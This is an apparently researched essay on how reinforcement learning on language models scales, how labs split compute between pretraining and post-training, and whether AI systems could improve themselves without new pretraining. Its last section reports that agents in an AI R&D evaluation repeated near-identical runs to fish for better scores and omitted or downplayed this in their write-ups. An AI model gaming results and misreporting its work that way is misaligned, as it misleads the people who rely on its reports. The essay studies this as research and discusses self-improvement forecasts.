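These fits have a narrower use than pretraining scaling laws. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes them as a way to predict the end of a run from its beginning, for comparing methods on one starting model. Predicting how a different base model would perform requires a new run. Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict later training depends on the training mixture and the subject tested.

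### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues got the largest single improvement by computing the model's last layer at higher precision during both answer generation and training, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. These runs use one group of chips to generate answers and another, running different software, to compute updates. The two groups produce slightly different probabilities for the same token, and each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort the training.

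A developer without that fix might have concluded that the base model could not exceed 52%. Faults in the training method may therefore look like limits of the base model, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that uses a single recipe.

However, the gains from such fixes don't keep adding up. The researchers combined their best choices into one recipe, then removed them one at a time. Every version reached about the same ceiling, within a margin of error of 0.02, and they differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger one. Several of the improvements seem to have been fixing the same instability.

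Using a larger batch with that recipe raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, as did letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Both changes slowed early progress. Allowing longer answers more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300.

A better starting model helped more. With the same recipe, Meta's much larger Llama 4 Scout had a fitted ceiling of 0.71, ten points above the smaller model's. That gain is about three times what either the larger batch or the longer answers achieved. Scout also overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though that fraction excludes the compute used to pretrain Scout, and the two models differ in more than size.

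The ceiling therefore depends on the base model, recipe and problem set together, and it describes performance on problems much like the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so a model can reach its limit on unfamiliar work sooner than these curves show.

### Varying the pretraining as well

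Comparing two finished models can't show which part of their pretraining made the difference. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining directly. They used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

They gave their models the same sequence of stages as a language model:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learned to predict the next move in games that people had played on the website Lichess. Models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion weights.
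2. **SFT.** The model learned to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move. All of this "reasoning" consists of chess moves, with no words.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model solved chess puzzles under GRPO. It earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 if any move did not.

The main comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning at four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights. Most runs were too short to come near a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues used a straight-line approximation to the rising part of the S-curve:

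score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it was not trained on. N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the reinforcement learning compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ operations. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained for each tenfold increase in C.

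As a hypothetical example, a lightly pretrained model might score 40% at the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gain 5 points with each tenfold increase, while a heavily pretrained one might score 60% and gain 8. With a hundredth of that compute, they would score 30% and 44%, so the gap between them would grow from 14 points to 20 as compute rose to the reference amount.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and this rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as training continued. Pretraining loss predicted the final score better than it predicted the score before reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the token count. Model size had a weaker effect on that rate.

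For the 20-million-parameter model, the only one with runs long enough to fit the full S-curve, pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling. This agrees with the comparison between Scout and the smaller model, and here only the pretraining varied.

#### How to divide a budget

Shen and colleagues used the compute recorded for each stage of every run to work out the best way to divide a fixed budget. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak model. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-weight model. The fitted law puts this share at about 20% for budgets where a 50-million-weight model is the right choice and 28% for budgets where a 680-million-weight model is.

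Reinforcement learning's rising share of compute is compatible with Ord's shallow slopes. In the best plans, both stages grow and reinforcement learning grows somewhat faster, but pretraining still takes most of the compute. A developer who keeps one base model and puts all new compute into reinforcement learning follows these plans at first, then increasingly departs from them.

If similar proportions held for large language models, early reasoning models such as R1-Zero, with a share of about 4%, would have been well below the optimal share. That would help explain why improving on these models took so little compute in 2025. But the chess models are roughly a thousand times smaller than V3-Base, and nobody has published a similar sweep at that scale, so the percentages themselves may not carry over.

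The advice also depends on the measure, because the shares above are for pass@1. On pass@16, larger chess models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and some got slightly worse, while more pretraining kept helping. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in mathematics.

#### What happened to individual moves

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every move before and after training and see which ones became more or less likely.

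On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, two opposite changes became more common. In some positions, training raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. In others, training reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred, and the correct move stayed outside the top three. The effects of these two changes on pass@16 partly cancel out.

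Some of the moves that surfaced had been nearly absent, but the 5% threshold is generous, since a move just under it would often appear in 16 attempts. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a rare good move dominant, which is more than refining a habit, but doesn't require the model to have invented the move. The models also learned to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

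#### The check in mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested whether the law holds for language by pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and the same kind of reinforcement learning on school and competition problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher final score, and the slope again rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

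The study covers one small model on one subject, and the authors call it a qualitative case study. Still, it makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to chess.

### Curves from newer commercial models

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning.

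The pass@16 curve is interesting because it differs from the flat curves in chess. But Meta measured it on the model's training problems, and in the small-model experiments base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The charts report training steps but not compute. If answers got longer during training, later steps used more compute than earlier ones.

Meta also penalised long thinking during training, which is close to the remedy that Ord's reader had suggested. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. Better training can thus raise the score for a given number of tokens. Meta gives no figures showing how much this improves on the exchange rate of 10 to 3.

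Microsoft AI (2026) reports similar log-linear gains over many thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The company says it prefers models to learn capabilities themselves rather than inherit them by distillation. Several developers have now published smooth curves over long runs, so gains probably continue well past the first few hundred steps.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) provides evidence on how broadly post-training improves a model. It compares Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort, plotting the average score on tasks that Meta targeted in post-training against the average on tasks it did not target. At the same score on targeted tasks, the newer model did better on untargeted tasks. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which it says makes post-training gains carry over better. This explanation is plausible and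 comes from people who know the details, but Meta changed other things between the two models and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the base model.

### What repeated training on one base should achieve

Under the log-linear law, a developer who keeps adding equal runs to one model gains less from each run. If each factor of ten in compute adds 15.5 points on AIME, as in OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3, then the nth run adds 15.5 × log₁₀(n/(n − 1)) points. The second run adds 4.7 points, the third 2.7 and the tenth 0.7. In a year of thirteen four-week runs, the twelve runs after the first would add 17 points in total. To gain 15.5 points every time, the developer would have to multiply total compute by ten with each run.

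The extended run behind Olmo 3.1 is the best available check on this forecast. It roughly tripled the number of steps, or about half an order of magnitude, so the gain per tenfold increase was about 11 points on AIME 2025 and about 8 on AIME 2024. Both figures are close to OpenAI's slope, given how noisy a 30-problem exam is. They are a little lower, as expected for a model that already scored near 75%.

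Better methods change the forecast because they work like extra compute. If every run were twice as efficient as the one before, the gain would level off at about 4.7 points per run until the model approached its ceiling. A loop without pretraining therefore depends on a steady supply of better methods, and repeating the same training faster would not help much.

Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling in their experiments by correcting faults, enlarging the batch and allowing longer answers. Improving efficiency alone doesn't raise it. R1-0528, with its better algorithms and longer answers, fits this pattern. But a developer can correct a given fault only once, and cannot keep lengthening answers without using much more compute.

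The largest unknown is the effect of new kinds of tasks. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so it puts no limit on what a model could learn from different problems. A developer who moves from mathematics to software engineering starts a new curve, perhaps near its steep part. None of these studies measured how many curves one base model can support, or how much progress on one helps with the next.

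In chess and in the small mathematics model, better pretraining made scores rise faster during reinforcement learning and reach a higher level. The longer a developer keeps training an old base instead of pretraining a new one, the more compute each further point takes, and the more a new base would gain from the same reinforcement learning.

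## The record of spending and the return to new base models

If gains grow with the logarithm of compute, a developer should expand reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the budget and reconsider once it is a large part. Spending in 2025 and 2026 roughly followed this pattern. At several companies, spending on reinforcement learning rose from a few per cent of the cost of pretraining to more than 100 per cent. OpenAI, which by most accounts had kept an old base model the longest, then pretrained a new one.

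### Why the first gains were cheap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote in a passage quoted by Epoch AI. He expected companies to raise this to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. His essay, reposted on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, supported limits on chip sales to China, so he had a reason to play down what DeepSeek had done. But DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, which is between the $0.1M and $1M he mentioned.

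Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until late 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. As an illustration, it assumes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. In the table, pretraining stays at $200 million and the cost of post-training rises tenfold at each step.

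| Post-training | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $202 million | – |
| $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
| $200 million | $400 million | 82% |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 450% (5.5 times as much) |

On a logarithmic curve, all three steps bring about the same gain. The first costs $18 million and the last costs $1.8 billion.

In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI announced it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Ord reproduces a chart from the launch that shows the two stages as about equal. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI also said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

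Together, these statements imply that reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as pretraining for Grok 3. If the pretraining was the same for both models, total training compute rose by about 80%, as in the third row of the table. This calculation relies on a launch chart and a round number. xAI also says new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as efficient, so Grok 4's effective training compute may be far higher than its raw compute.

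### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if the compute used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which was rising about fourfold a year.

To reach this date, Epoch AI estimated that R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used at least 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. At three to five months per factor of ten, closing this thousandfold gap would take 9 to 15 months. DeepSeek's GPU-hour figures later showed that R1's reinforcement learning had used about a quarter of the compute Epoch AI assumed. Starting from that lower figure would add two or three months at the same pace.

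Companies have disclosed only a few ratios between the two stages:

| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | About 5% | Published GPU-hours |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 10% | Implied by xAI's statements on Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | Launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100%, counting all post-training | Company statement |
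| Beam | October 2026 | Over 170% | GPU-hours |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | About 400% | GPU-hours, partly estimated |

The figures for R1, Beam and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small come from Lambert. Lambert concluded in December 2026 that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining, but warns that GPU-hours exaggerate the change because chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

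The first half of Epoch AI's forecast was about right. xAI reported equal spending within two months, and Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached it. Some developers were much further behind. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that post-training compute was around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Kourabi and Patel are analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and the companies have not confirmed their estimates.

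The predicted slowdown is harder to check, because no leading developer publishes compute figures for successive reinforcement learning runs. R1 and Beam allow a rough comparison. Beam's run took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, 48 times as many as R1's, and used much faster chips. Over the 21 months between them, compute would have grown nearly 180,000-fold at a rate of tenfold every four months, or 11-fold at a rate of fourfold a year. Even if each of Beam's chips did ten times the work of R1's, the increase would be about 500-fold. The early pace clearly did not continue between these two runs, though Beam is not a frontier model, and OpenAI's runs may have grown faster.

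Lambert also reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divided their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These shares include experiments, so they don't give the split for a single model. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The shares do show that Anthropic and OpenAI moved most of their compute to the later stages while continuing to pretrain new models.

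### Beam: the same pretraining, far more reinforcement learning

In October 2026, the American startup Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that uses 23 billion of them for each token. As Deutscher reported in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (2026), Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks with 6,144 GPUs. The company then mid-trained it to strengthen its reasoning and let it handle longer texts, and afterward ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 GPUs.

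A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute at six operations per active weight per token. For Beam, that gives 6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3-Base used 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, which also gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. By this measure, Reflection did no more pretraining than DeepSeek did nearly two years earlier, so the change in the ratio came entirely from reinforcement learning. Beam's pretraining may still have taken more GPU-hours than V3-Base's, despite the newer chips, so GPU-hours are a crude way to compare companies.

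Some of the extra reinforcement learning went into making answers shorter. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, said that a model trained with a crude penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this by training on more than 100 million attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A company that serves many users can recover the cost of such training through cheaper answers, even if test scores hardly improve. Growth in reinforcement learning compute therefore does not reliably indicate growth in ability.

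Beam was not the best even among open models. By the companies' own scores, it trails the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

Besides compute, labs need to spend money on suitable tasks for a model to practise on. Kourabi and Patel report that simulated copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. The total is several million dollars, more than ten times the compute cost of DeepSeek's final R1 runs. Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk, but most candidates are unusable. In one open project, an automatic process started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and kept 21,336 tasks, about 5%.

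### OpenAI's base models from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI argues that extra compute brought larger gains in post-training than in pretraining, and that OpenAI could not yet use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good training tasks were scarce, and competition from companies such as Anthropic left little time. The comparison covers only the final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

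Analysts at SemiAnalysis give a less flattering explanation. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that, as of November, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The qualifier "widely deployed" matters because OpenAI did pretrain GPT-4.5 in that period. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel went further and said that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone had driven 18 months of gains. They added that OpenAI had since fixed its pretraining problems. Press reports from December 2025 support this, quoting OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that the company had solved key pretraining problems while developing a model codenamed Garlic.

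The claim about a single base is too simple if it means the base never changed, since the later knowledge cut-offs of GPT-4.1 and the released o3 suggest at least one round of mid-training. Kourabi and Patel may mean only that OpenAI never repeated the main pretraining run. The clues about the later models are OpenAI's published cut-offs and launch prices, and outsiders' tests of each model's knowledge.

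| Model | Knowledge cut-off | Price per million tokens, input and output | Likely base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 and $10 | GPT-4o's pretraining with later mid-training |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 and $14 | Disputed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | $1.75 and $14 | Probably the same pretraining as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 and $15 | Probably the same pretraining as GPT-5.2 |
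| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 and $30 | New |

One informal test measured how well the models knew about recent deaths, by month of death. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 showed similar patterns, including a dip in accuracy for late 2023, which suggests that they share the same original pretraining. GPT-5.2 did not have that dip, but did badly on deaths between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Some commentators take this, the higher price and a knowledge cut-off 11 months later as evidence of a new and larger base. Others still think GPT-5.5 was the first model with a new base. If so, a flawed round of mid-training could explain GPT-5.2's results. The different pattern of knowledge is better evidence of a new base than the price is, but the test cannot rule out heavy mid-training on the old one. Kourabi and Patel, writing after GPT-5.2 came out, made no exception for it.

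If GPT-5 did come from GPT-4o's pretraining, the gain between them is the largest measured from a single pretraining run. GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI made that gain in 15 months, while at the pace of ordinary models it would have taken about three and a half years. Reinforcement learning cannot account for all of it, because GPT-4.1, which lacks o1-style reasoning training, was already nearly nine points above GPT-4o.

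There is much less doubt that GPT-5.5 has a new base model. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identifies it as the model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, "I think of Spud as a new base, as a new pretrain," and added that it drew on perhaps two years of research.

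Brockman probably meant a newly pretrained base model, though one online commentator found the words "I think of" suspicious and wondered whether he meant a very large round of reinforcement learning. He had just explained that pretraining produces a new base model on which OpenAI builds further improvements, and he went on to describe reinforcement learning as a separate, later step. The doubled price also fits a larger model, although OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 responds as quickly as GPT-5.4.

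### Had reinforcement learning run out of room?

The return to new base models could mean that further reinforcement learning on the old ones was no longer worth the money. The timing gives some support to this explanation, since OpenAI changed its base model at about the time when another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have become very expensive. But it could also be that both stages were worth the money, and that OpenAI went back to pretraining once it could do it well.

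OpenAI's attempts support the second explanation. It pretrained GPT-4.5 while reinforcement learning was still producing its fastest gains, so it was not waiting for those gains to end. Brockman's "two years" is imprecise, but it would date the start of the research behind Spud to about spring 2024, before OpenAI announced o1. Kourabi and Patel also attribute OpenAI's continued use of its old base model to technical trouble rather than a strategic choice.

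Other developers kept improving their base models. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining. Google was spending little on reinforcement learning at the time, so it is very unlikely to have turned to pretraining because reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains. Microsoft AI emphasised science, mathematics and coding in the mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1 to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

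Cursor comes closest to a direct test of whether gains had run out. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that performance was still climbing after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model used for Composer 1. Cursor measured this on its own benchmark and did not disclose how much compute it started from, so the result may describe only the steep early part of a curve. A month later, Cursor switched to a new base, Kimi K2.5, for Composer 2, even though reinforcement learning on the old one was still working. It kept the new base for Composer 2.5, and Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

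A weaker version of the first explanation is probably true. Each further point of improvement costs more than the last, so a new base can become a better use of money long before the old one stops improving. Rush reports that lower pretraining loss is linked to better results from reinforcement learning, which makes switching more attractive. No leading developer has published a curve that flattens on a frontier base, and the spending record can be explained without one.

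Switching to a new base model has also become less wasteful. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy practice environments once and reuse them for later models, and they use records of earlier runs in mid-training. Much of the investment in reinforcement learning therefore carries over to a new base, though the developer must pay for the training compute again. Pretraining can be quick for models below the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights, in under three days, then spent nine days on reinforcement learning. Keeping the old base would have saved about a quarter of that time.

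## Whether AI systems could improve themselves without new pretraining

Skipping pretraining helps a developer more when the rest of the development cycle is fast. Leading developers release a frontier model every one to two years, so a three-month pretraining run is a modest part of the time between releases. If AI systems were improving their own successors, the same three months could be most of the cycle. Tom Davidson modelled this delay in Forethought's March 2025 research note on retraining.

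### How much retraining slows the loop

Davidson uses a standard growth model in which AI systems do all the research. In its usual form, software becomes 2^r times as efficient each time the total research done so far doubles. If research also goes faster in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. The number of software doublings needed to double the pace is then:

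N = r ÷ (r − 1)

With r = 1.25, N is 5, which is Davidson's rough central estimate. He thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

This calculation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. If each new generation also needs a training run, doubling the overall pace requires halving both research time and training time. Halving research time takes five software doublings. Halving training time takes one more, which the developer uses to train an equally good model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. This raises N, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace, from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If N were one, retraining would raise it to two, so the proportional delay is largest in the fastest scenarios.

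The estimate of six assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model with a more sudden start. It begins when the first system able to do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run, and software is improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. All the compute goes to research unless the model is retrained, in which case half goes to training it continuously. Better algorithms help only the new training, so they take months to outweigh the original 100 days. The table gives the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the spreadsheet model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

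| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson's main comparison, 5 months against 16, uses N = 3, which is more aggressive than his central estimate of N = 5. The total time is finite because each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes 1.2 months, the infinite series takes 1.2/(1 − 0.79), or just under six months. Davidson's figure is a little lower because progress in his model also speeds up within each doubling. The numbers are also rough. For the retraining model, his table gives 13-fold growth in effective training compute over 200 days, while the text gives 100-fold.

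Davidson left post-training gains out of his model. He noted that these gains and cheaper ways of running AI systems might together allow a very fast takeoff without training from scratch. The version of his model without retraining suits improvements that take effect immediately, such as better prompts and tools, and "perhaps also fine-tuning".

Reinforcement learning falls between his two cases. It skips pretraining, but each round still needs a training run, and the length of that run determines how fast the loop goes. R1-Zero's run took eight days and Beam's took four weeks. A loop with rounds as long as Beam's would take about 10 months for N = 3, as in the 30-day column. Beam's pretraining and reinforcement learning together took about eight weeks, so a loop with both stages would take between 10 and 16 months. By this model, skipping pretraining would save a few months at most.

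Even that saving depends on reinforcement learning on an old base model bringing the same gains as a new model. Davidson's model sets no limit on how far a base model can be improved, and he estimates r from software progress in general, so r may be lower for post-training alone.

A self-improvement loop without new pretraining could run at this pace only if gains continued with each round of training, new checkable tasks kept becoming available, the gains carried over to AI research, and AI systems made the improvements themselves.

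### Gains from one round to the next

Few of the 2024 and 2025 cases involved a second round of reinforcement learning on the same base model. One that did, R1-0528, gained a lot on AIME but little on Epoch AI's broader index, and the scaling studies suggest that repeating the same kind of training produces smaller gains each time.

Progress across the whole field sped up but did not keep accelerating. Since the first reasoning models, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line. If models were speeding up their own improvement, the line should curve upwards. This is only weak evidence against a self-improvement loop, because people did most of the research in this period and little feedback was possible.

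Some researchers expect the gains from further training on a fixed base model to level off. Three researchers discussed the question on a September 2026 podcast, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a Chinese summary, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that a model trained indefinitely on one base will at some point approach saturation, which is why developers eventually train new bases. He also estimated that mid-training on synthetic reasoning already takes a model 80% of the way to its final reinforcement learning checkpoint. If so, a developer who repeats only the reinforcement learning is working on the remaining 20% of that progress.

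Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a model training platform, said that after hundreds of small updates by SFT or a form of distillation, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. He said reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights less, but this also means it can add little new knowledge. These claims are expert opinion, not published measurements. If he is right, a model that keeps updating itself without new pretraining would have to trade keeping old abilities against gaining new knowledge.

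Training rounds can already be very short. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours, deploys it if it does better on an internal benchmark and discards it otherwise. At that speed, training time hardly matters, and progress depends on how much each round improves the model.

### Whether checkable tasks run short

RLVR uses up its tasks as the model learns to solve them, so each round needs harder ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of this kind would slow a software intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but would not stop it from accelerating.

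In the essay, Forethought concedes most about the period before an explosion starts, accepting that the automation of AI research could be significantly delayed. Developers have plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to build training tasks for most parts of AI research, or record researchers' screens as they work. The 2025 releases are consistent with this concern, since their gains outside mathematics and programming came mainly in areas that developers had trained them for.

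A further shortage would appear once AI systems passed the best humans. Many of today's training tasks draw on existing human work. For example, a model may have to rebuild a complex piece of software, with the original as the standard for checking its work. Above human level, AI systems would have to invent both the task and the standard. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and that models can write better demonstrations by thinking for longer.

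Forethought's main argument is that a lack of human material would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, as long as it delays each improvement by the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 6, 5 and 4 months, and each now takes 50% longer. They then take 9, 7.5 and 6 months, so progress still accelerates. If the delay compounded, multiplying the three times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, the improvements would take 9, 11 and 14 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought expects the proportion to stay roughly constant. It also points out that training data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

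Models understand the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such training data would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented. A model could therefore match people on existing methods and still fall behind them on its own inventions. AI systems could write many examples for each new technique, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from purely synthetic text than from a mixture that includes human writing.

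Forethought argues for a self-improvement loop that can pretrain new models, and its case is weaker for a loop that cannot. Some of its ways around the shortage, such as algorithms that learn from less data when training from scratch or a replacement for the Transformer, require a new base model. With a fixed base model, the main remaining options are synthetic data, longer thinking and better use of the information in a prompt.

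The essay also notes that some algorithmic improvements work well only in larger training runs, a problem it counts as a shortage of compute. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of software improvement, r would halve too, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Davidson's central value for r would fall from 1.25 to about 0.63, and when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

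The supply of checkable tasks can also grow in ways hard to foresee. When DeepSeek trained R1, it could not grade mathematical proofs reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs that a computer can check. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Computers can now check some work that needed human graders in early 2025, but not yet everything models produce.

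### Transfer to AI research

The largest early gains were in competition mathematics, which helps a system improve itself only if the skill carries over to AI research. Evidence of this carryover from the fixed-base cases is weak, because DeepSeek's models hardly improved on METR's software tasks and OpenAI's larger gains may be partly due to new base models.

AI research also involves several different skills. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for agents working without human help between August and October 2026. The agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Developing a model ordinarily involves both. The lower figure is for programming, which developers have trained models heavily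 to do, so strong coding scores do not guarantee reliable work on a lab's own systems.

O'Neill distinguishes research with a measurable target from research in which nobody can state the target in advance. His example of the second kind is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token of large amounts of text, and no amount of optimising game-playing scores would have led there. RLVR suits the first kind. A self-improvement loop could go a long way on that kind of research, because work on a known training recipe usually has a clear score, but it might not find the next method that improves models as RLVR did in 2024.

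### Whether AI systems can do the improving

Human researchers designed the methods and chose the tasks behind the capability jumps of 2024 and 2025, while AI systems mainly supplied training material, such as R1-Zero's solutions. These cases therefore show what one round of self-improvement might gain if AI systems did the research about as well as those researchers. Several groups have since tested whether AI systems can do research at that level.

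#### Inventing a training method

The most relevant test is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, because the agents had to invent a post-training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The agents had to improve on the baseline by themselves, from the first idea to the final experiments. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came out too recently for either model to have seen it.

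Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for time, it achieved 15%, and the improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents also exaggerated their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Without people in the loop, such errors could accumulate, because the next round would build on methods that do not work.

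The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding its method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the paper's result even when given the full text.

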